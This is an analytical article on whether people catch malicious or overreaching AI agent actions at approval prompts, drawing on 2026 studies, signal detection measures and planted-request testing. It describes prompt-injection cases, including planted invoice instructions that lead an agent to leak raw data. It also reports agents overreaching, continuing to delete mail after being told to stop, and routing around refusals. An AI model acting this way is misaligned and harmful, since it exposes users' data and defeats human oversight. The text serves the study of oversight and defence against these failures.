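# Do People Notice When They Are About to Approve a Malicious AI Agent Action?

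## What a person is asked when an agent wants permission

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through software, such as reading mail, editing files or paying a bill. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call that specifies one action and its details (send this file to this address), and ordinary software then executes the call. Between these two steps, a developer can add an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the action.

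Nothing requires developers to include a permission prompt. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets the model find and call tools on its own judgement. Its specification says that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't require this or prescribe a particular screen. Even so, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that, as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products it reviewed ask the user to approve individual actions while the agent works.

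### The usual arrangements

The simplest approach is to ask before every action that could matter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this in Manual mode. It can read without asking, but it stops before it edits a file or runs a command that could change the system, and the user either approves that one action or allows it from then on. These requests can be frequent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, where the company's coding agent Codex took 10,000 actions. Most stayed within the sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network connections an action can reach. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody under manual approval.

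Standing rules reduce the number of permission requests by letting a person set a whole class of actions to "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the agent tries to act. An "allow" rule can permit far more than its author realises. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. The company counts 5% who allow any command outright and another 43% whose rules let the agent start an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script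 can do almost anything its user can.

Under automatic review, a second model decides instead of the person. In Codex, a separate agent judges the proposed action by the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely damage. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the reviewer sees only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic strips out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and its current documentation lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

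Finally, users can switch the prompts off. Claude Code's setting for this is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page lists an equivalent for Codex, with the alias `--yolo`, that also removes the sandbox. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed.

Products mix these arrangements, and a user can't always tell which one is in force. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked every time an action fell under a permission setting, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no chance to approve or refuse actions. It opened Gmail without asking, although the same step needed permission in chat mode. The Claude chatbot created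 an email draft without asking, even though they had chosen the setting "Needs approval". The browser's log had marked the call as requiring no approval.

### Where a bad action comes from

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that redirects the agent from the user's task to an attacker's. It works because a language model receives the user's instructions and the documents it is handling as one stream of text, with no firm line between instructions to follow and content to read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, with the model in place of the person who gets the email. Early attacks were blunt commands on web pages, but newer ones resemble office mail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints a 2025 example, a friendly follow-up about "restructuring materials" that states in passing that the reader's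 assistant has full authorisation to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, that email worked half the time on ChatGPT when the user had asked for research on the day's messages. Models have since become more resistant. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded in roughly 3% to 4% of OpenAI's tests on its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. That rate still leaves an agent that reads hundreds of outside documents a week with a lot of exposure.

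A malicious action is one that serves an attacker's purpose, whether or not the agent detects this. Agents also do damage without an attacker, and Anthropic lists three causes besides injection.

The most familiar cause is overreach, where the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. One user told Claude Code to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete a batch of them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have been meant for a different task. In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong, and takes a shared resource for a test copy or another person's branch for its own. The remaining cause is a model that pursues an aim of its own. Anthropic wrote that it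 was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it.

These causes differ in how easily the person at the prompt can spot the problem. Overreach tends to be clear from the request itself. If an agent asks to delete remote branches, the user only has to compare that with what they wanted. When an agent is honestly mistaken about which database is the test one, the user may well be mistaken too. An attacker can make the request look ordinary. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with its own aims might also hide its intent behind a harmless-looking request, or do harm inside the sandbox, where no permission request appears.

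The experiments also differ in what leads the agent to overreach. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies approval when an attacker controls some of what the agent reads, while Yan's simulated agent overreaches on its own initiative. Good results against one of these threats are weak evidence about the other.

### The invoice example

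Hossain and colleagues open with a case that is worth following closely. A user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and to send the external auditor "summary totals only". Among the documents is a note from a vendor, and somebody has planted instructions in it. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. (The authors leave the attacker's gain open; one can imagine that the attacker already reads the auditor's mail.)

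A conventional prompt shows the user that the agent wants to send a file, what the file is called, and who will receive it. All three look right because the user has permitted the tool, the auditor is the correct recipient, and report.csv is a natural name for a report. Showing the full tool call would not help much, because the exact address and file name are also correct.

The screen doesn't show why the action is wrong. To recognize the problem, the user would have to know that the file contains raw rows, that the agent put them there several steps earlier, and that this breaks a restriction the user typed at the start and may have half forgotten. If the prompt offers a way to open the attachment, a user who did so would see the rows. They still wouldn't see the vendor's note, so they would naturally assume the agent had been a bit careless.

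Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a person can recognise only by relating the request to earlier events. They contrast it with a local violation, which is evident from the request itself. If the planted note had told the agent to mail report.csv to a stranger, for example, the violation would have been local, because the permission prompt would have shown the strange address. OpenAI's developer guide, *Safety in building agents*, illustrates prompt injection with a nearly identical cumulative violation, in which an agent sends raw customer records instead of the intended summary.

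### Five things that must all happen

For the user to stop report.csv from going out, five things have to go right, in this order.

1. The system asks. If the user has a standing rule that allows mail to the auditor, no prompt appears. Nor does telling the agent to ask guarantee that it will. Yan recounts how a safety researcher instructed an agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. Her instruction was text for the model to interpret, and no software stood behind it to hold the action back.
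2. The person looks. They read the request, with its file and recipient, before they press anything.
3. The person understands the effect. Here that means knowing that "send report.csv" will put the raw rows in the auditor's hands.
4. The person suspects it. One can understand perfectly well that the rows are going out and assume that the auditor needs them. Suspicion takes a comparison with "summary totals only", and a readiness to believe that the agent has gone wrong.
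5. The person refuses in time. Nobody can call an email back. In the inbox case the researcher did notice, and told the agent to stop, and it kept deleting.

If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it did, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. These figures are invented, but they show how an approval process can let through about two bad actions in five even when each step usually works. It also matters which step fails. Larger type may get more people to look at the invoice request, but it won't help them understand it, because the request leaves out the decisive fact. A study that shows every participant a prompt assumes that the first step always succeeds.

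### Who is supposed to catch it

Developers' documentation often makes users responsible for checking an agent's actions. In its security documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic writes, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." OpenAI advises people to review the details when an agent asks for confirmation, and to make sure the action looks correct and they are comfortable with the information it would share. Both rely on users recognising a bad action when they see it.

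Wang and colleagues make a serious, detailed argument for that presumption. They argue that approval depends on whether the action matches what the user wants, which only the user can judge. A request like "fix this bug" leaves out a lot of context, and a more capable model can't recover what was never in the text. For example, only the user would know if the auditor had called that morning and asked for the raw rows after all. A second model acting as judge is also open to the same kind of manipulation as the model it guards. They add that all 21 products they examined keep the user involved through approvals, rules or limits on what the agent can reach, and they interpret this as evidence from experience that users should stay involved.

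Their main example of a user expressing intent directly is a rule that lets the agent read one project folder, which software can check instantly. This is a good case for standing rules, but pressing "approve" is a different act because the user is reacting to a proposal that somebody else has framed. The appeal to industry practice is also out of date. Four months after their count, Anthropic handed most routine approvals to a model by default, although Claude Code still falls back on asking the user when that model blocks three actions in a row.

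The opposing view is that users themselves will hand over access. Trębacz and colleagues write that people approve commands without fully understanding the consequences because they lack expertise, are fatigued, or both. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, told an interviewer that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports the remark and his comparison to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. The comparison is only an analogy, but Anthropic has data. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in an experiment Anthropic ran with paid testers, most let a dangerous command through. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer automatic reviewers, so they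 have a product to promote. Wang and colleagues do not, but they concede much the same, describing users who face dozens of prompts in a single task as "OK-button machines".

So the two camps disagree more about the remedy than about the facts. The user in the invoice example knows exactly what they wanted, but may still press "approve" because they don't notice that the request departs from it. Even Anthropic, with some reason, wants both automatic and human review. Its documentation for auto mode tells people not to treat the automatic reviewer as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

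The 97% approval rate can't show whether users were approving requests without scrutiny or whether nearly every request deserved approval. Anthropic's own data give some indication that people can say no, since the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. But they may reject a plan only because they want the work done another way, which doesn't require suspecting an attack.

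## How to measure whether a reviewer is reliable

Judging a reviewer's reliability takes two measurements, one on malicious requests and one on harmless ones, because an overall approval rate mixes the two. The catch rate is the share of malicious requests the reviewer refuses, and the miss rate is the share they approve. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests they refuse.

Anyone who publishes a catch rate should also publish the false refusal rate, because a person who refuses everything catches every attack but also stops all the work. Less extreme cases are easy to misread. For example, a redesigned prompt that raises the catch rate from 60% to 80% may only have frightened people into refusing more of everything.

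Anthropic's tests of the automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode show a tradeoff between wrongly blocking ordinary actions and missing overreach. The tests used 10,000 ordinary tool calls and 52 real cases of overreach. A fast filter, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreach. When a slower check re-examined whatever the filter had flagged, wrong blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. Reporting only one rate could make either version look better, depending on which rate was reported.

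### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. The theory grew out of radar research in the Second World War, according to CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) is one of several recent papers that apply it to people who oversee AI systems.

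The theory supposes that each request makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, which we can picture as a point on a line. Malicious requests arouse more suspicion on average than legitimate ones, but the two overlap, so an odd but legitimate command can look worse than a well-disguised theft. The reviewer has a threshold somewhere on the line and refuses any request above it.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for malicious requests and the average for harmless ones, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both follow from the two measured rates:

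d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)] / 2

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person refuses malicious and harmless requests equally often, and so can't tell them apart (or isn't trying to). A positive c means they want strong evidence before they refuse, and a negative c means they refuse readily.

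A hypothetical reviewer catches 80% of malicious requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is about 2.12 and c is about 0.22, a slight lean towards approving. If a stern memo made this reviewer more suspicious but no better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones, they might catch 90% and wrongly refuse 20%. Their d′ would still be about 2.12, but c would fall to about −0.22.

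Designers need to know whether sensitivity or the threshold has changed. A warning alone can shift the threshold, but improving sensitivity takes better information or more skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models that accept or reject another system's recommendation, describes two possible effects of a long display of careful working. It could make errors harder to spot, which would lower d′, or it could make the models more likely to reject any recommendation, which would move c and raise false alarms on correct work.

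The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much among harmless requests as among malicious ones, which often isn't true. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) had 31 professional airport screeners judge images both in their normal way and under instructions to call threats more readily. Their d′ was lower under those instructions, though nothing suggests that they had become worse at telling threats from harmless bags. This is probably because some threats are much harder to see than others, which makes suspicion vary more among threats than among harmless images. Requests from a hijacked agent vary in the same way. Any reviewer can question a stranger's address, but the raw invoice rows inside report.csv are very hard to notice.

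Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating an adjusted measure alongside d′:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false refusal rate)]

Here, s is the spread of the harmless cases divided by the spread of the malicious ones. The suggested value for baggage images is 0.5, but nobody has established the right value for approval prompts. With s at 0.5, the reviewer who catches 80% of malicious actions and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones scores about 1.88. A reviewer who catches 89% and wrongly refuses 30% gets about the same score, although their d′ is about 1.75 rather than 2.12. So if people refuse far more often under one version of a prompt than under another, a difference in d′ is weak evidence about which version better helps them tell malicious actions from harmless ones.

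### When attacks are rare

Neither d′ nor c accounts for the base rate, the share of all requests that are malicious. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and the reviewer with the 80% catch rate answers 10,000 requests. Ten are malicious, and the reviewer catches eight. The reviewer also refuses 10% of the 9,990 harmless requests, or 999. Of the 1,007 refusals, eight are correct, which is under 1%.

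| Invented reviewer | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c | Attacks caught, of 10 | Harmless requests refused, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 99% of everything | 99% | 99% | 0 | −2.33 | 9.9 | 9,890 |
| Refuses 7% at random | 7% | 7% | 0 | 1.48 | 0.7 | 699 |
| Main example | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 8 | 999 |
| Main example after the memo | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 9 | 1,998 |

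Whether stopping eight attacks is worth 999 needless refusals depends on how much harm each attack and each refusal would do. If a needless refusal wastes one minute, about two hours are wasted per attack stopped, which is a small loss if the attack would have emptied a bank account. With the memo, the reviewer catches one more attack but makes another 999 needless refusals, which waste nearly 17 hours. CREATE, writing about aviation security, calls the choice of an acceptable trade-off "an inherently subjective value judgment", but the theory can use that judgement once someone has made it.

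The share of refusals that are right also depends on which requests reach the reviewer. If software could approve nine in ten of the harmless requests without asking, and still passed on every malicious one, the same reviewer would wrongly refuse about 100 requests instead of 999. About 7% of their refusals would then be right, with no gain in skill. This calculation ignores any effect of rarity on attention, so a reviewer who rarely sees an attack would do somewhat worse in practice.

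### Attackers who try again

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If a reviewer catches each attempt with probability 80%, independently of the others, the probability that they catch all of five attempts is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The attacker therefore has about a 67% chance of getting at least one of the five past the reviewer.

An agent that meets a refusal tends to look for another way to finish the job, so a reviewer may have to catch several attempts. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. A cap on refusals helps, such as the limit of three blocked actions in a row in Claude Code's auto mode. With a cap of three, a human reviewer with the 80% catch rate would have a 51% chance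 of catching every attempt, up from 33%.

Real attempts are seldom independent, though, so assuming independence can overstate or understate the risk. A person who recognises the first attempt may shut the agent down, which prevents a second. Or the 80% may be an average over people, with four in five catching this kind of attack every time and one in five never catching it. In that case, the chance of catching all five attempts is still 80%, so repeated attempts don't help the attacker.

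An attacker who learns from refusals succeeds more often than the simple calculation suggests. *Queue & AI* (2026), which presents a model of work that passes through human review, warns that adversaries who discover which cases get little scrutiny can concentrate their attacks on them. If the catch rate fell ten points with each attempt, from 80% on the first to 40% on the fifth, the reviewer would stop all five only 7% of the time. A test that gives each person a single planted attack can't show how the catch rate changes across attempts, so some participants should face several attacks in one task.

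### Why a 93% approval rate is not a catch rate

Anthropic reports in its engineering post on auto mode that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Neither this figure nor the company's separate count of 97% measures how carefully people read the requests or how often they catch malicious ones.

In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, ten of them malicious, a reviewer might approve 9,300 and refuse 700. A perfect reviewer could reach those totals by refusing the ten attacks and 690 harmless requests they didn't want for ordinary reasons, such as the agent choosing a clumsy way to do the job. An inattentive reviewer could reach them by refusing 700 harmless requests and approving all ten attacks. Both reviewers have an approval rate of 93%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of zero.

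We could learn much from the approval rate only if attacks were common. If a fifth of all prompts were malicious, users who refused 7% of all prompts could have refused at most 35% of the attacks. Nobody suggests that ordinary Claude Code users face attacks that often.

To work out a catch rate from the approval rate, Anthropic would have to know which requests were malicious and whether users approved them. An ordinary log is a poor source for this, because an attack that a user approved without noticing looks like any other approved request. It would also help to know which kinds of action triggered a prompt, how long users spent reading each prompt, and why they refused requests.

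*Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and not necessarily because their trust is growing. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 agent users, recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, before an experiment. Thirteen used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, but it makes inattention a plausible explanation for the 93%. It doesn't show how often people catch malicious actions, since someone who skims prompts may still stop at a glaring one.

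### Testing with planted requests

The direct way to measure both error rates is to plant requests that the tester knows to be malicious or harmless. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose this for staff who review the actions of AI companies' internal agents. The tester would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. They describe such tests of the monitors but know of no published equivalent for the reviewers. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that human review of AI decisions is meaningful. Simulated phishing campaigns use the same approach.

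For an approval prompt, a workable procedure would run like this:

1. Write harmless imitations of the malicious requests that matter. If the person approves one, software intercepts it, so that nothing is really sent or deleted, and gives the agent a plausible reply.
2. Vary the difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that check scientific papers, offers a pattern. Its authors planted errors at three levels from subtle to blatant, spread 12 of them over three copies of each paper so that no copy looked suspiciously bad, and kept a clean copy for counting false alarms. A blatant request to an approver might mail a file to a stranger, and a subtle one might send the auditor the raw invoice rows.
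3. Mix the imitations into real work, under the permission settings people normally use. If a standing rule lets one through without a prompt, the approval system has missed it, but the person never had a chance to refuse. Count those cases separately.
4. Keep the imitations rare. A person who meets one every few minutes is doing a different job from a person who meets one a month.
5. Tell people that tests take place, but never when.
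6. Record every decision, on planted and real requests alike, and the time each one took. Half a second on a long command is good evidence that nobody read it. Half a minute proves less, because the person may have been looking at something else.
7. Debrief soon afterwards. Ask what the person thought the request would do, whether anything bothered them, and whether they guessed that it was a test. The answers help to show whether they failed to look, to understand or to suspect. The same conversation can sort the real requests they refused into needless refusals and sensible ones.

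Evidence from forensic science supports the secrecy in step 5. Forensic laboratories have long given their analysts announced tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a national study from 1977 in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on announced ones.

Hundl and colleagues ran a disguised testing programme at a crime laboratory in Houston, and its records show some of the practical problems. Between 2015 and 2018, a separate quality team that reported directly to senior management slipped 973 fake cases into the laboratory's work, eventually aiming for 5% of each section's monthly output. Analysts finished 901 of them and recognised 51 as tests. They noticed clues such as handwriting too neat for a police officer's or several kits with consecutive case numbers, and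 one examiner noticed that a gun came from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test, fined them a dollar for a wrong guess, and used their reasons to make better fakes. An approval test could do the same, and report the results with and without the tests that people recognised.

The laboratory counted all 901 cases as satisfactorily completed. In one case, an analyst and a supervisor had both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, but the case passed because the drug analysis was correct. Anyone testing an approval step should decide in advance what counts as a miss, including unclear outcomes such as when a person approves a request and reports it a minute later.

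### How many planted requests

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 planted requests and no misses. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of 300 catches in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. With one miss, the tester needs about 475 requests. Small tests prove very little, since 20 catches out of 20 are still compatible with a miss rate of 14%. A rough estimate takes only slightly fewer requests than the 300-request test, with about 250 needed to measure a catch rate of around 80% to within five percentage points.

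The formula for d′ also fails when a reviewer has a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction. It adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of trials, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. The same correction is applied to the false refusal rate.

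Testing reviewers this way is slow because planted requests are rare. At one per hundred prompts, 300 planted requests take 30,000 prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, describes users who would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. At 200 prompts a day, 30 people would need a working week, and one person would need 150 days. Pooling results across people is reasonable for judging the approval step as a whole, but each person would see only ten planted requests, and someone who catches all ten could still have a miss rate of 26%. Using 300 copies of one trick also wouldn't show how well reviewers catch a different one.

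### What airports have learned

Airports have used planted tests on a large scale for years. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger) describes how the software gives screeners feedback. A message appears when they catch a projected image, miss one by not responding within a set time, or raise an alarm over a bag that had none. Many countries require the system, and under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

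Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, cite earlier hit rates (the airport term for catch rates) of about 80% to 90% for screeners, and found 88% at the European airport they studied. They asked 51 screeners there to rate 600 of the projected images. After correcting for the extra missed images in their sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic, for example because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would put it. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for closed bags. They conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would find a real threat. They think it is better suited to comparing screeners, since those who score well on projected images also do better in a certification exam.

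Projection also changes the performance it measures. Screeners miss a larger share of threats when threats are very rare, and airports use projection partly because the inserted images make threats less rare. A screener's score therefore describes their performance while the programme is running. Similarly, a company that tested an approval step with planted requests for a month and then stopped could not assume that the catch rate would stay the same.

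The system is less useful when nobody manages its data. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit for the US Congress, found that nearly 14% of American airports had reported no projection results in 2013. Some new X-ray machines had run for long periods with projection switched off because of software problems. Hofer and Schwaninger had already warned that scoring an individual fairly requires pooled data and a large, representative library of threats.

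American airports also run covert tests, in which a person tries to carry a prohibited object through the checkpoint. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration brought in a contractor to repeat its local staff's tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. GAO reports that officials already suspected local tests were hard to keep secret, since airports struggled to find role players the screeners wouldn't recognise. The scores are classified, so outsiders can't check whether a high hit rate on projected images goes with a high catch rate at the checkpoint.

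Even a trustworthy score from airport screening would poorly predict how well someone reviews approval prompts. A screener is looking for threats, and any weapon appears in the image. The person approving an agent's request is usually busy with the task they gave it, and in the invoice case the screen doesn't show the fact they need to decide correctly.

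## Experiments in which people approve or refuse agent actions

In three experiments from 2026, researchers mixed an agent's bad requests with good ones and recorded whether people refused the bad ones. Catch rates ranged from 14% to 76%. The experiments differed in what participants could see, what else they were doing and what counted as a bad request, and these differences probably explain most of the variation.

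### Disguised requests on four screens

Hossain and colleagues studied the problem in their invoice example through an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen, and judged 12 requests, six malicious and six harmless, after two practice runs. The requests came from agents handling email and calendars, cloud documents or procurement, after up to 12 steps of work. Two-thirds of the malicious requests were cumulative violations, like the invoice case, and the rest were local ones, such as a forbidden recipient.

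The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. Another showed the full tool call, including the exact file and recipient. The event log added the user's original restriction and everything the agent had done so far, in chronological order. The linked summary, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but showed how they were connected. In the invoice case, the text just above the buttons said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The reviewer still had to notice that this broke the restriction.

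| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Full tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People who saw only the short description approved more than half of the attacks, probably because they didn't have the facts. They answered comprehension questions correctly 57% of the time, against 82% with the linked summary. Reflexive clicking is a poor explanation, since they took a median of 16 seconds to decide.

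Both d′ and c changed. People with more information were better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones, but they also refused more readily, which blocked some legitimate work. If people with the linked summary had refused harmless requests only as often as those with the short description, 8.3% of the time, they would have caught about 65% of the attacks with their d′ of 1.77. They actually caught 76%, compared with 45% for people with the short description, so better discrimination accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement. The adjusted measure d_a also rises, from 0.72 to 1.57 with s set to 0.5.

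All four groups leaned towards approving, with a c above 0. Half of the requests were malicious, so a c of 0 would have been best for a reviewer who thought both kinds of error equally bad.

The advantage of the linked summary over the event log is much less certain than the table suggests. People approved 29 of 120 malicious requests with the summary and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for the type of task, the number of steps and differences among people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the difference at −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8, so the summary could be much better than the log or slightly worse. They didn't preregister their analysis, and they don't report whether they assigned people to screens at random. I put more weight on the drop in approvals from 55.0% with the short description to 32.5% with the log, which is nearly three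 times as large as the difference between the log and the summary.

Better-organised evidence may raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) compared two displays of what a computer-using agent had done by asking people whether the agent's result was correct. The improved display barely helped them tell correct results from incorrect ones (a gain of 0.18 standard deviations), but it raised their confidence by 0.56, including when they were mistaken. In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, confidence tracked accuracy somewhat better with the linked summary than with the log.

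The summary gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests (23%) with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too compressed to convey a long chain, but 23% is about the usual miss rate for the summary. People using the log did better on these requests than on the other malicious ones, of which they approved 32 of 90 (36%). With only 30 decisions per screen, this difference may be noise.

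Participants also saw only correct summaries. In a separate test, the software that traces where a file's contents came from flagged 107 of 120 staged violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It did worse on cumulative violations (69 of 80) than on local ones (38 of 40). In real use, some reviewers would therefore get a reassuring summary of a malicious request, and nobody has measured how often they would still recognize the request as malicious.

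### Overreach in plain sight

Yan tested requests that involved no attacker and had nothing hidden in them. Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount or recipient. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to getting to the airport and wrapping up a trip. Eleven actions were part of the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks.

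Under per-action approval, 34 people decided on all 18 actions. For another 44, a model reviewed the actions first, allowing eight and passing ten to the person. The remaining 35 wrote four standing rules before the day began, and then saw a prompt only when a rule was set to "ask".

| Overreach action | Approved under per-action approval | Approved under model review | Approved when a user's rule said "ask" |
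|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
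| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People under per-action approval caught about 60% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the legitimate actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66. They could tell overreach from legitimate actions about as well as Hossain's volunteers with the linked summary, which makes sense because the request itself contained the information they needed. But they were nearly as inclined to approve as the volunteers with the short description.

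Under model review, participants approved nearly half of the overreach actions, even though the model escalated all seven of them and only three legitimate ones. Participants also knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, against eight under per-action approval, so they probably read the prompts. But the prompt didn't include the model's reason for stopping, and people may have taken it as a routine check. The approval rate was six percentage points higher than under per-action approval, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size.

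### Why people chose "ask"

The 35 people who wrote rules produced 140 in total, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". People chose "ask" partly because the categories were broad. An "allow" rule for spending would cover both the airport ride that the user wanted and the lounge pass that they didn't, while a "never" rule would block both. Before the task, Yan had asked everyone about two examples in each category. People who gave different answers to the two examples usually chose "ask" for that category (53 of 66 cases).

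Broad categories can't be the whole explanation. For private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", though "never" would have blocked no legitimate actions. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, which people couldn't have known when they wrote the rule. But even people who had answered "never" to both examples in a category, or "do it automatically" to both, turned that answer into a standing rule in only 11 of 22 cases. Choosing "ask" let them put off committing to a rule, but it meant deciding later with a specific and often helpful-looking proposal on the screen.

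The 66.8% approval rate under these rules overstates the difference from the other groups, because the people most opposed to an action could block it in advance and never saw the prompt. A fairer comparison counts every overreach action, whether a person or a rule decided it. By that measure, 148 of 245 (60.4%) went ahead, still well above the other groups' 40.3% and 46.1%. People approved 133 of the 148, and "allow" rules let through only 15.

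Yan's design can't show why people who wrote rules approved more. Perhaps they took each prompt as a sign that the assistant was behaving properly, because they had told it to check with them. The groups also differed in which actions ran without a prompt, so the rules themselves may not be the cause.

### Was it really overreach?

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since many people would be glad to have an assistant confirm their flight even if they hadn't asked. Without the airport call, the approval rate falls to 32.4% under per-action approval, 39.8% under model review and 60.7% under "ask" rules. The order of the three groups stays the same.

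People also disagree about which agent actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found only moderate agreement among reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A measured catch rate for overreach therefore depends partly on who labeled the actions. Labels for malicious actions are less open to dispute, because hardly anyone wants their data stolen.

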